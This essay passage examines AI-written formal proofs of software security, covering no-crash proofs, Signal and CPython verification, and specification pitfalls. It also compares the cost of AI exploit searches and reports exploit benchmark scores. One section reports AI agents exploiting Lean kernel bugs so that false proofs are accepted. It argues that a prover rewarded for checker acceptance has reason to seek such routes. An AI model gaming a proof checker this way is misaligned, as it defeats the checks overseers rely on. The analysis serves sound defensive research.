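The companies applied the method to 239 entry points, each a harness of this kind, in 123 libraries. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives the total length of the proofs as about 180 million lines. Claude also found and patched hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, an average of more than one per library. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Lim and colleagues note that others appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes. Fuzzers rarely try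 such inputs because they process small ones much faster. In a separate exercise, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard.

These results are strong evidence that proofs are within reach for ordinary software, but the theorems are modest. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) rightly calls them "bounded no-crash properties". They establish much less than seL4's proof, which describes everything the system does. The 123 libraries are less than a tenth of the projects in OSS-Fuzz, and the model covers only sequential programs.

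A harness usually makes one fixed series of calls to the library, so the proof covers only that series. Lim and colleagues have built broader harnesses for 29 libraries, which allow any series of calls that the library's rules permit, and have published them as a challenge for others. They expect these to be harder to prove, because the prover must reason about series of any length and about data that persists from one call to the next. The October proofs cost little partly because they prove a weaker claim, and the cost of proving the stronger one won't be clear until somebody proves a good number of the broader harnesses.

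### Proofs that get stuck

The toy parser shows why an attempted proof finds bugs. To prove the unrepaired version safe, a prover has to show that the message always fits in the reserved memory, which means that

n ≤ (n + 4) mod 65,536 for every n from 0 to 65,535.

For n up to 65,531, the sum does not wrap, and the inequality is obvious. At n = 65,532, the first of the four remaining lengths, the sum wraps to 0 and the inequality becomes 65,532 ≤ 0. This is false, so the proof fails, and the case that breaks it is a message that overflows the parser.

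A proof can get stuck even when the code has no bug. The version of the parser that receives its message in chunks accepts a chunk of c bytes if c ≤ n − used, and its proof depended on the invariant 0 ≤ used ≤ n. Without this invariant, the prover must allow for states such as n = 100 and used = 200. In 16-bit arithmetic n − used is then 65,436, so the parser would accept a chunk far too large and write out of bounds. But the parser never reaches that state, because used starts at 0 and the check keeps it from passing n. The prover has to work out whether it is missing an invariant or has found a flaw. If it suspects a flaw, it can try to build an input that leads to the bad state and run the parser on it. The existential claim is then easy to check, and a mistaken suspicion wastes little effort.

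Once the bug is confirmed, the agent has to repair it. The easiest way to stop a parser from crashing is to make it reject every message, which also makes it useless. Lim and colleagues report that the pipeline therefore penalises patches, gives extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logs every patch for an audit. A good patch for the parser would come with a proof that it handles messages of up to 65,531 bytes as before.

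People found bugs by trying to prove code correct long before AI did. The seL4 team reported in 2009 that testing and early use of the system had found 16 defects, and that verifying the C code had found another 144. Now an AI agent can attempt a proof for code whose owners would never have paid for one.

Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, made such an attempt on CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code. They had Claude Opus 5.5 copy its functions line by line into Lean. One of these calculates how many numbers are in a range. For a range that starts at lo, stops before hi and goes up in steps of step, the answer is

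1 + (hi − 1 − lo) / step, rounded down.

From 0 to 10 in steps of 3, this gives 4, for the numbers 0, 3, 6 and 9. The original uses arithmetic that wraps around at 2⁶⁴, and the Lean copy has to wrap the same way. A copy using ordinary whole numbers would miss the kind of flaw that the toy parser has. The agents therefore tested each copy against the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it, and a second agent reviewed the work.

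So far 4,071 functions have passed that review, and the copies and proofs come to 613,318 lines. The agents have covered only 16% of CPython. The work has produced 418 bug reports. Most are about small faults, but about 55 describe ways ordinary Python code can crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory.

Smaller cases also support this. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a post by Boris Cherny, who leads development of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. Cherny used a couple of short prompts to have Opus 5.5 formalise one of the company's software kits, and got 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus attribute this result to the need to state every assumption explicitly, but add that a run like this "doesn't yet answer" whether the code is correct. category.xyz's *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes how proofs about critical parts of the Monad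 blockchain exposed bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed when searching at a high effort setting. The team also found that proving code correct often led them to simplify it, and sometimes to make it faster.

This complicates premise 4. An attacker can run the same procedure as a defender and stop at the first real bug, while the defender has to fix that bug and continue to the end. Within one such run, completing the proof takes at least as much work as finding the first bug. But that bug often only causes a crash. Turning it into a working attack can take much more work, as the Firefox bugs showed, and nobody has compared that work with the work of finishing the proof.

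### Signal's messages

Google DeepMind published a more ambitious kind of proof in November 2026. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified security properties of libsignal, the reference implementation of the protocol that the messaging app Signal uses. "The program never crashes" would be a poor rule for such software, since a messenger can send everyone's messages to a stranger without crashing, so someone had to specify what secrecy means for libsignal.

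The system therefore has one agent write the specification in Lean under human guidance, and people approve it. A team of other agents then looks for proofs without human help. The system accepts a proof only if Lean confirms that it establishes the approved specification. The theorems are about machine code, as in the work on RISC-V, but here the code is for AArch64, ARM's 64-bit instruction set.

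The proofs cover two parts of the protocol. In the handshake, called PQXDH, two people agree on a secret key by a method designed to withstand quantum computers as well. The Triple Ratchet then keeps replacing the keys as the conversation goes on. Chaudhuri and colleagues proved four properties:

- **Handshake secrecy:** an outsider does not learn the key that the two people agree on.
- **Authentication:** each of them is really talking to the person they think they are talking to.
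- **Forward secrecy:** someone who steals the current keys cannot use them to read earlier messages.
- **Post-compromise security:** after such a theft, the conversation becomes secret again once the two sides have exchanged fresh keys.

Some of the proofs use a symbolic model, which treats encryption as a sealed box that only the right key opens. Others use a computational model, where the attacker may run any efficient algorithm and the proof must show that the chance of success is negligible. Researchers had already proved properties of the protocol's design, but according to Chaudhuri and colleagues, these are the first proofs to connect such properties to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

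The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust. In the summary of their announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) mention only "over three million lines". The 26,000 lines would be a little under 1% of that, which fits a figure in Schock (2026), *AlphaProof Code*, that people had to review about 1% of the code. The share is tiny on either count, but mistakes matter most in these 26,000 lines, and they are three times the length of seL4's C code.

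Schock says the process took four weeks, for a kind of task that had previously taken teams of experts years. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the proofs cover only a test program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not the rest of libsignal.

DeepMind also tested whether the system could detect insecure code. Researchers put two old, already repaired bugs back into an isolated copy of the code. Schock reports that in both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the copy was insecure. A proof is an unusual way to certify a vulnerability, since for a memory error, an input and a sanitizer's report would have been enough. But a single run may show no sign of a secrecy failure, as with the server that answered with 16 random-looking bytes, so here a proof took the place of an exploit. Two bugs is a very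 small test, though, and since both were repaired earlier, they may have appeared in the model's training data.

### A program for ordinary PCs

Few people run their software on RISC-V, as Anthropic concedes in a remark quoted in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026). Most of the libraries run on x86 or ARM processors with a larger standard library, glibc. The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 began work on the x86 version of the problem in mid-September 2026, using AI models under expert guidance. By the end of October they had published a proof about one complete program, from the moment Linux starts it until it exits.

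Leip illustrates how much harder the work is on real machines. Before a program's own code begins, glibc on x86 executes around ten times as many distinct instructions as the small library used on RISC-V. One part of that start-up, comparing two strings, takes 14 instructions with four jumps on RISC-V. On the x86 processor that Zellic chose, glibc uses a highly optimised version with 316 instructions and 45 jumps, and a proof has to cover every path through them.

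The theorem still has large exceptions. It assumes one particular processor and a Linux kernel that always grants the program's requests for memory. It also allows the program to crash during start-up, and specifies how the run must end only if the program's own code starts running. Six weeks is a short time for such a result, but the theorem covers far less software than the RISC-V proofs do.

### Length and price

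| Proof | What it establishes | Lines of proof | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 lines of C follow their specification | 200,000 | Experts, over about 20 person-years |
| CertiRocq, one step | The step preserves the meaning of programs | 6,000 | Claude, guided by a person, in 94.5 hours |
| 123 OSS-Fuzz libraries | 239 harnesses never crash on inputs under 64 MB | About 180 million | Claude |
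| Signal test program | Four security properties of one-to-one messaging | About 6.5 million | Google DeepMind's agents, in four weeks |

The seL4 team produced about 10,000 lines of proof per person-year. At that pace, 180 million lines would have taken 18,000 person-years. This comparison exaggerates the gain, because an agent has little reason to write short proofs. OpenNET gives about 600,000 lines of proof for a typical program of 18,000 RISC-V instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. The seL4 proof established much more with 23 lines per line of C, and a line of C usually becomes several instructions. An expert would presumably have found shorter proofs for many of the libraries, but length matters less when nobody has to read them.

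Those 600,000 lines would fill about 30 MB at 50 characters a line. The message that overflows the toy parser takes 64 KB, so a typical proof is more than 400 times as long, and many real exploits are much shorter than that message. This gap is consistent with what complexity theory suggests, though much shorter proofs may exist. The bugs that need tens of megabytes of input are an exception, because that input is about as long as a proof that the repaired program is safe, although a short script could probably generate the input.

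The cost in money is harder to establish. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes a proof that took six billion tokens and produced 13 million lines of Lean, or roughly 460 tokens a line. If the library proofs used tokens at the same rate, a proof of 600,000 lines would take about 280 million tokens, and all 180 million lines would take about 83 billion. At an assumed price of $20 per million tokens, that is about $5,500 for one proof and $1.7 million for all of them. The true costs could be much higher or lower. Proofs about machine code are repetitive, which should make them cheaper per line than new mathematics, but failed attempts add to the cost. Even at ten times this estimate, one proof would cost about $55,000, which is less than many engineers earn in a year, whereas seL4 took twenty person-years.

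A large company can easily pay $5,500, or even $55,000, to know that an important library cannot crash on any input a harness can give it, but either sum is a lot of money for a volunteer maintainer. Lim and colleagues list the token cost among the things that must come down before verification can become routine.

Premise 4 therefore holds only in a much weaker form. The proofs are still long and take more computing than running a fuzzer for an afternoon. But proving this class of theorem no longer takes years of work by a handful of specialists, which used to be the scarce resource. Machines now write and check the proofs. People still have to decide what to prove, which took almost no new work for the no-crash theorems but a great deal for Signal.

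### Proofs after the code changes

A theorem about a compiled program applies only to that exact program. If a developer edits one line or switches to a newer compiler, the result is a different program that needs its own proof.

Suppose the developer of the repaired parser enlarges the label from four bytes to eight. The parser now reserves n + 8 bytes but still accepts every length up to 65,531. The first line of the old proof would have to become "if n ≤ 65,531, then n + 8 ≤ 65,539", and 65,539 is too large for 16 bits. The checker rightly rejects the proof, because lengths from 65,528 to 65,531 now overflow. Lowering the limit to 65,527 repairs both the program and the proof.

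Harmless changes break proofs too. Adding an instruction near the start of a program moves everything after it, so a proof that refers to fixed addresses fails even though its reasoning still holds. According to bliudze.pages.dev's *Formal verification goes mainstream 2026*, maintaining proofs for an industrial codebase that changes daily seemed prohibitively expensive except for a few high-value targets such as cryptographic routines.

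More automation alone did not solve the problem. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), Leonardo de Moura created Z3, a program that settles logical questions automatically, and Microsoft used it to catch thousands of defects. But Z3 was too brittle for proofs about whole programs, because minor edits to the code could disrupt its search. De Moura started the Lean project in 2013 to combine automatic proving with proofs that people build step by step.

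The seL4 team also reported in 2009 that the effort a change takes depends on how many invariants it disturbs. A new system call that combined several existing ones took a day to write and less than a person-week to prove. Another change altered less than 5% of the code but disturbed assumptions throughout the system, and proving the system correct again took about a person-year.

An AI agent can do much of this labour. Re-proving is already routine for the OSS-Fuzz libraries, since every patch leads to a new theorem. An agent with the old proof can often keep the lemmas about unchanged functions and rework the rest. How much effort this saves in practice is unclear. Lim and colleagues still list reusing proofs across libraries that share code as future work, although nearly every program uses standard routines for copying memory or comparing text.

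A project can reduce the proof work by proving only the versions it releases, but this works badly for urgent security repairs. If a proof takes four days and attackers already have an exploit, the maintainers will want to publish the repair at once and prove it afterwards. Users then spend those days with a version that has no proof, which is still better than keeping the old version that is known to be vulnerable.

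Exploits go out of date as well. One that depends on where data lies in memory may fail after the developers recompile the program, and the attacker then has to adjust it. But the old exploit still works on machines whose owners haven't installed the new version, and the attacker can look for those.

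## What a checked proof takes on trust

Running an exploit against a live server tests the server itself, including its hardware, its settings and any features its owner has forgotten. Checking a proof tests a mathematical description of the server against a written rule, and either could be wrong. To get from a checked proof to a secure system, a defender needs three claims to be true:

1. **Theorem:** every behaviour of the formal model M obeys the specification S.
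2. **Model:** M includes everything the real system can do. (It may include more, which makes the proof harder to find but not wrong.)
3. **Specification:** behaviour that obeys S does no harm that the defender cares about.

If all three are true, the system is secure. But a proof checker supports only the claim about the theorem.

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is fairly confident that a reported bug exists, because a person can review the report. Keles has much less confidence in the statement that a system is "formally verified", since a mistake in any definition or model can invalidate the result. Keles is still optimistic about verification, but wants people to say which properties they have proved about which program.

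An exploit also depends on a specification wherever its oracle needs one, as the logic bugs showed. But an attacker who runs it on the real target doesn't have to check whether a model fits, and if a stranger takes control of the machine, the failure is obvious without a formal rule. A defender can't test a universal claim this way, because no run of the system covers every case.

### A true theorem that permits a leak

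The repaired parser reserves n + 4 bytes, copies in the n-byte message and leaves the last four bytes for a label. Suppose it returns the whole block to the sender as a receipt before it adds the label. The last four bytes then hold whatever the program last stored there, which might be part of another user's password. An attacker who sends a million messages can collect up to four million bytes of this data.

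The theorems that the parser never writes or reads past the end of the reserved memory are still true. To exclude the leak, the specification also needs a rule that the receipt depends only on what the sender sent, and somebody has to think of that rule.

A specification that demands too much is usually easy to notice, because the proof fails. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, gives an example. A short Lean statement that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3 looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but no valid proof of it exists.

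A specification that demands too little makes the proof easier, and the proof checker reports no error. Tolmach and Klaus describe an AI translator that was given the false step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the right answer is 45). The translator made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the condition is impossible and the false step becomes provable. Similarly, the unrepaired parser is safe for every message with n above 70,000, but only because a 16-bit length can't be that large.

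An easy precaution is to also ask for a witness, a case that meets all the theorem's conditions. The parser's owner could ask for one message that the theorem covers and the parser accepts. This would expose an impossible condition, but not the leaking receipt.

### Who writes the specification

The no-crash theorems came from existing fuzz harnesses, while people had to approve the specification for Signal. Other projects have divided the work differently.

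The cryptography company Succinct used Claude to formalise 30 pages of arguments, which no outside expert had reviewed, about VEIL, a tool that adds zero-knowledge to existing proof systems. Dalal reports in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that Claude drafted the definitions and theorem statements, then wrote the proofs largely on its own. Staff spent most of their time on the project revising the definitions, over dozens of rounds. They could leave the proofs to Claude because the proof checker, Lean, rejects wrong proofs, but it can accept a wrong definition, so a person has to notice the error.

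The definitions were harder than the proofs for several reasons. Claude's code worked but was hard to read, and Claude could not find a good way to express interactive protocols, so the team designed one by hand. Claude also gave the imagined attacker less information than a real one would have, which makes a security theorem easier to prove but less useful. It also repeatedly reversed the order of "for every" and "there is", a mistake that is easy to overlook but can completely change the meaning. For example, "for every password there is a guess that matches it" is true of any login system, while "there is a guess that matches every password" means the system has a back door.

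Dalal recommends writing the definitions by hand next time and using the model only for proofs. Even so, the project took only one to two times as long as writing the original paper, whereas formalising by hand often takes ten times as long. It also exposed a mistake in the paper, which described one protocol as leaking nothing when it could leak a negligible amount.

A short specification can still be hard to review. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured the Lean files for ten mathematical results that OpenAI published in August 2026. The proofs took up 20.6 MB and the statements 55.6 KB. But the statements relied on 218 custom definitions, and the project's own records list the work as "agent-reviewed". Four weeks after OpenAI published the results, people were still arguing about whether one of the formal results meant what OpenAI said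 it did.

Kallel and El Louadi argue that no machine can finish this kind of review. A computer can check that a formal statement matches what someone wants only if it has a formal version of what they want. Someone must then judge whether that version is right, and writing another one only repeats the problem. The argument is sound and rules out certainty, but people can still gather better evidence that a specification is right. Two people can write specifications independently and have an AI prove them equivalent, or a defender can check that a specification rejects a program's past bugs. AI reviewers can also help, although Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which such reviewers missed a quarter of the faults in AI-written specifications.

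Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, go further and argue that faithful translation from ordinary language is harder than the halting problem, though again only in the general case. Much of their argument concerns written proofs, which remain unconfirmed if an AI gives Lean a valid proof that differs from them. That matters less to a defender, who needs the right formal theorem but doesn't need a correct English argument for it.

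Specifications written by specialists can also be wrong. Symbolic Software (2026) reports an error in a library's specification of ML-KEM, an encryption standard. The library's developers describe the ML-KEM part as verified. The company says that the error had been there since the first version in August 2024, and that the developers had told their tools to accept the module that would have exposed it without proof. Symbolic Software is in a public dispute with the developers, so this is one side's account.

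### A flaw in exempted code

Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor written in a memory-safe language. Cloud companies use these monitors to run customers' virtual machines and keep them apart. Memory-safe languages such as Rust let programmers exempt particular operations from the compiler's rules. A virtual machine monitor needs these exemptions because it has to communicate with hardware through raw memory addresses.

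The flaw was in one of the exempted operations. A malicious program inside a virtual machine could use it to write out of bounds in the memory of the host, the computer that runs the virtual machines. An attacker could easily crash the host this way, but Mythos Preview failed to build an exploit that did more. The flaw was still unrepaired in April 2026, so Carlini and colleagues did not name the project.

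The mistake was to apply the general theorem about the language to a program that contained code the theorem does not cover. The theorem itself was sound, and so was a specification that forbids out-of-bounds writes. Anyone who took "memory-safe" to describe the whole monitor was assuming that its programmers had made no mistakes in the exempted parts. A reviewer can at least use the exemptions to decide where to look, and they are usually a small part of the program.

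The model can also misrepresent code that it does cover. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of how Etcd, a widely used database, keeps its copies in agreement. Claude returned essentially the model from the appendix of the paper that introduced the method Etcd uses. It passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Formal models written by leading AI systems scored almost 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the program.

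Proving theorems about the compiled program avoids that kind of mistranslation. Keles points out that it also removes the need to trust the compiler, but people still have to trust the models of the processor and of Linux.

### False proofs that Lean accepted

Even the claim about the theorem depends on the proof checker working correctly. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, that he had produced with AI assistance. Lean's kernel accepted it, as did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel written in another programming language.

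De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains how it got through. Lean lets users define new kinds of data in terms of existing ones. When the kernel processed certain nested definitions, it dropped some of their parts without checking them, so a nonsensical expression in those parts could go undetected and lead to a contradiction. The old version of nanoda did check those parts, but an unrelated bug let this expression pass. Kiran Gopinathan reported the problem on 28 July, and Lean's developers had a fix an hour later.

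In the security advisory *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, Brossard (2026) used a bug in Lean's kernel to prove that 0 = 1. Lean's report of the assumptions behind the proof listed none. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the bug made every statement provable. Brossard warned that an attacker could use it to prove any safety property a customer required. For example, it would have allowed a "proof" that the unrepaired parser never overflows.

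More bugs came to light in August. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) lists several further ways to reach a contradiction. The table compares three of them with the July bug:

| Fault in Lean's kernel | What happened with nanoda |
|---|---|
| It skipped parts of some nested definitions (July) | An old version accepted the false proof because of a different bug |
| It misjudged whether some expressions were propositions | It accepted the false proof too |
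| Whether it treated two expressions as equal could depend on which ones it had compared earlier | It rejected both known exploits |
| A 32-bit counter could overflow and corrupt the kernel's memory | It was not affected |

The overflow is the same kind of mistake as the toy parser's. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could have used memory corruption in the checker to obtain a proof that some other program never corrupts memory.

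OpenAI's internal models found the fault in the equality test, and an OpenAI agent then wrote two exploits for it. De Moura commented in July that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels". This weakens the case for accepting checked proofs from an untrusted AI, because that case assumes the checker works whatever the prover's aims. An honest prover is unlikely to find these bugs. The July bug, for instance, could be reached only by sending a definition directly to the kernel, bypassing the part of Lean that normally prepares it. But an AI rewarded whenever the checker accepts its proof has a reason to look for such routes.

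All these faults were programming mistakes, not flaws in Lean's logic, so the developers could repair them. They also added more kernels. The October release comes with four besides the official one, and a command that checks a proof with all of them (De Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*).

Claude wrote one of these, con-leche, and proved it consistent under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts can be interpreted in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, so if con-leche accepted a contradiction, set theory would contain one too. Con-leche takes about 100 seconds to check Lean's main mathematical library.

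The official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so a bug in the official kernel could in principle have let a faulty proof through. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) quotes the philosopher James Fetzer's question, "How do we verify the verifiers?", which he said leads to a regress. Con-leche also depends on Lean's compiler. To guard against compiler bugs, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug would then have to affect both languages in the same way to go unnoticed.

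If two kernels each accepted one false proof in 1,000, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept only one in a million. But an attacker can design a false proof that both accept, as the Collatz example shows, so the real protection is weaker. Each extra kernel still forces the attacker to find another bug. But according to de Moura, the current way of running outside kernels cannot handle the largest proofs, such as Anthropic's 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem.

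A proof checker can also mislead a user when its kernel's logic has no fault. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 marking a nonsensical proof as correct because of a bug in the code that cuts up strings.

### Definitions that every kernel accepts

Checking a proof with extra kernels does not catch a misleading definition. Sonny demonstrates this with small Lean files in *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*. One proves "2 + 2 = 5" after redefining the plus sign to add an extra 1. Another proves that 1 is prime, using a definition of "prime" that omits the requirement that a prime be at least 2. Lean, its separate rechecking tool and nanoda accepted both files because each theorem is true under its own definitions. Only someone who read the definitions would notice the trick. However, both rechecking tools rejected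 another file that switched off Lean's kernel check.

The same thing could happen with the parser. Suppose the specification defines the size of the reserved block as n + 4, which is what the programmer intended, but the program reserves (n + 4) mod 65,536. The theorem "n is never larger than the block" then has a one-line proof that every kernel will accept, but the unrepaired parser still overflows when n is 65,532.

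Large projects can have too many definitions to read casually. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof is among the longest in mathematics. Xena counts about 5,600 lines of definitions that determine what the theorem means, and its author has not met anyone who claims to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, since a mistake would probably have made such an intricate theorem false. A successful proof that a program never crashes is weaker evidence for its definitions, because a mistake in the definition of "crash" could easily make the theorem true of a program that does crash.

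### Fetzer's argument

Fetzer made a more general case in 1988, in an article called *Program verification*. His main target was the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who had written that the text of a program is enough, in principle, to deduce everything that will happen when it runs. Fetzer replied that "program" has two meanings here. It can mean an algorithm, which is an abstract object like a triangle or a number, or it can mean something that makes a physical machine behave in a certain way. The argument goes:

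1. Deduction can give certainty about abstract objects.
2. A running program is a physical process, and people can learn how physical processes behave only through experience, which never gives certainty.
3. So no proof can guarantee what a running program will do.

Ten verification researchers called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" in a letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989). They objected that Fetzer was attacking a straw man, because people in the field did not claim to offer absolute guarantees. Fetzer answered that Hoare and Dijkstra had made such claims. He also denied calling verification useless, and said his point was that nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it can guarantee how a program will perform.

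Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, describes the more useful replies to Fetzer. Bevier, Smith and Young treated verification as a physical science whose purpose is accurate prediction, and argued that a model detailed enough to include individual logic gates leaves only a small gap between model and machine. Dobson and Randell held that a proof rules out certain kinds of error but doesn't show that a program will work. Barwise thought Fetzer was right to separate the model from the machine, but that the gap was no worse than elsewhere in applied mathematics. People understand computers well because they built them, so models of computers are better than most.

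Part of Barwise's defence does not carry over to security. He argued that if the assumptions are close to the truth and the world is continuous enough, the conclusions will also be close to the truth. Software is not continuous, as Rushby's comparison with bridges showed. An attacker can also read the published assumptions and look for a case where they fail.

But the assumptions are usually much easier to examine than the program's behaviour. Someone reviewing a proof about the parser has to check the rule, the definition of the block's size and a few facts about the machine, instead of considering every possible message. Other projects can reuse the same processor model and proof checker, so they all benefit from careful work on either one. If the assumptions hold, the proof rules out a whole class of flaws, including ones that nobody has thought of exploiting. *Developments in Formal Proofs*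 (2014) notes that proofs concern idealised descriptions, not physical objects, but says that formalisation reduces errors in proofs further than any other available process.

Premise 3 of the pessimistic argument, that only a proof establishes a universal claim, therefore needs correcting. A proof establishes a universal claim about a model, and showing that the model matches the machine takes other evidence. Some of that evidence has to come from running the real program, which is why *Computational Logic* (2017) calls it a misconception that formal proof makes testing unnecessary.

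An exploit that works against a verified system shows that at least one of the three claims is false, but it doesn't show which one. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes such a test on lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents had written and proved theorems about. Fuzzing found a denial-of-service vulnerability in the code that reads archive files, which used a length field without checking it.

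## How cheap checking helps AI find exploits, proofs and patches

A checker can help an AI by picking out the few good results from many bad attempts, or by supplying rewards in training so that the next model makes fewer bad attempts. Both uses work for anything a machine can check. Whether easy checking helps attackers more than defenders, as the pessimistic argument concludes, therefore depends on how good the checkers are for each thing the two sides want from an AI.

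### The cost of one valid result

Suppose each attempt costs g to generate and c to check, and succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. Let E be the expected cost of one valid result. The first attempt costs g + c. With probability 1 − p it fails and the search has to start again, so

E = (g + c) + (1 − p)E, which gives E = (g + c) / p.

If a search of 1,000 runs at $20 each succeeds once, that suggests the chance p that a run succeeds is about 1/1,000. In this example, an automatic check costs almost nothing, and an expert charges $500 to review one attempt.

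| Who checks | Calculation | Expected cost of one valid result |
|---|---|---|
| A machine checks every attempt | $20 / 0.001 | $20,000 |
| An expert reviews every attempt | ($20 + $500) / 0.001 | $520,000 |
| A machine checks every attempt and an expert reviews those that pass | $20,000 + $500 | $20,500 |

Having an expert review every attempt makes the result 26 times as expensive, whatever p is. The last row assumes that the machine never passes a bad attempt. If it passed 20% of bad attempts, the expert would have about 200 false results to review, and the total would be about $120,000.

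One success isn't enough to estimate p precisely. At 95% confidence, p could be anywhere from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180, which puts the expected cost with automatic checking between $3,600 and $790,000. The attempts also may not be independent. If a model cannot recognize a particular kind of flaw, p is zero and more runs won't help.

### Searches for exploits

These numbers resemble those of a real search. Carlini and colleagues ran Claude Mythos Preview on OpenBSD about 1,000 times for less than $20,000 in total, and the most serious finding was the 27-year-old crash bug. The run that found it cost under $50, but they warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed. Counting only that bug as a success is a simplification, since the search produced several dozen other findings. If there were 40 in all, they cost about $500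 each. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000 and found several important vulnerabilities.

Better models reduce the cost mainly by raising p. In the Firefox test, the number of working exploits rose from 2 with Claude Opus 4.6 to 181 with Mythos Preview. If both models had the same number of attempts at the same price, the cost per exploit fell about 90-fold. Carlini and colleagues also gave each model one run on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in open-source projects. Mythos Preview took complete control of ten targets, and Opus 4.6 of none. Even Mythos Preview succeeded in only about one run in 700, so the search would be impractical if people had to check every run.

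Newer benchmarks test whether AI can turn a known flaw into a working attack. *ExploitBench* (2026) uses 41 repaired bugs in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Google has offered $10,000 for the first working exploit of each. According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark scores 16 separate abilities without any human or AI judge. For the hardest ones, an exploit has to answer a challenge several times while the test rearranges the program's memory, so an attack that relies on one remembered address fails. Mythos Preview was able to run arbitrary code on 21 of the 41 bugs. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so on two.

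*ExploitGym* (2026) has 898 vulnerabilities, including bugs in V8 and the Linux kernel. For each one, the model receives an input that triggers the flaw and must use it to run code with unauthorised privileges and return a secret flag. With two hours per task and some defences switched off, Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15 tasks (1.7%) and Mythos Preview on 157 (17.5%). Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, but an AI judge ruled that 69 of them came from a different vulnerability than the intended one, though these would still be successes for a real attacker. In November 2026, Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026) reported a score of 48.5% for OpenAI's new security model. Differences in time limits or defences could explain part of the rise, but probably not most of it.

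Filtering out failed attempts also lets a model that usually fails find a working exploit. If each independent attempt has a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one of eight works is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%. Anthropic's smart contract benchmark allows eight attempts and counts the best. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts in the benchmark's latest version, for $35 million in simulated revenue.

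Two recent cost figures cover entire searches, including failed attempts. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (November 2026) describes a system that found and confirmed 948 flaws in Linux that let an ordinary user gain greater privileges, and wrote a patch for each. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) had GLM 5.3, a freely downloadable model, study Firefox patches that users had not yet received. The model built working exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. A published patch shows where the flaw was, which raises p.

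### Rewards in training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. A common method compares each attempt with the average of its group. If all eight attempts in a group fail, none is better than average, and the model learns nothing from them. The same is true if all eight succeed. The chance that a group contains both successes and failures is

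1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

This is about 57% if one attempt in ten succeeds, but only 0.8% if one in 1,000 does. A success rate this low was acceptable in the OpenBSD search, but training on tasks that hard would waste nearly all the computation. Trainers can start with easier tasks or give partial credit, for which a graded scale like the one in *ExploitBench* would be useful.

AI models can also get better at writing exploits without being rewarded for it. Carlini and colleagues state that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" Mythos Preview to have these skills, which emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. The same improvements made the model better at patching. Ordinary programming is also easy to check, for example by running a program's tests, and skills learned that way may carry over to both attack and defence.

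Specialised training can add to this. According to 机器之心's *国产安全大模型的最强扫地僧！跨越从发现到利用漏洞的天堑* (2026), a Chinese team further trained the general model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for security work. The resulting model, MopMonk-DS-1.0-Preview, scored 24.3% on ExploitGym, nearly 60% higher than the original model's score.

### The clean-reward argument

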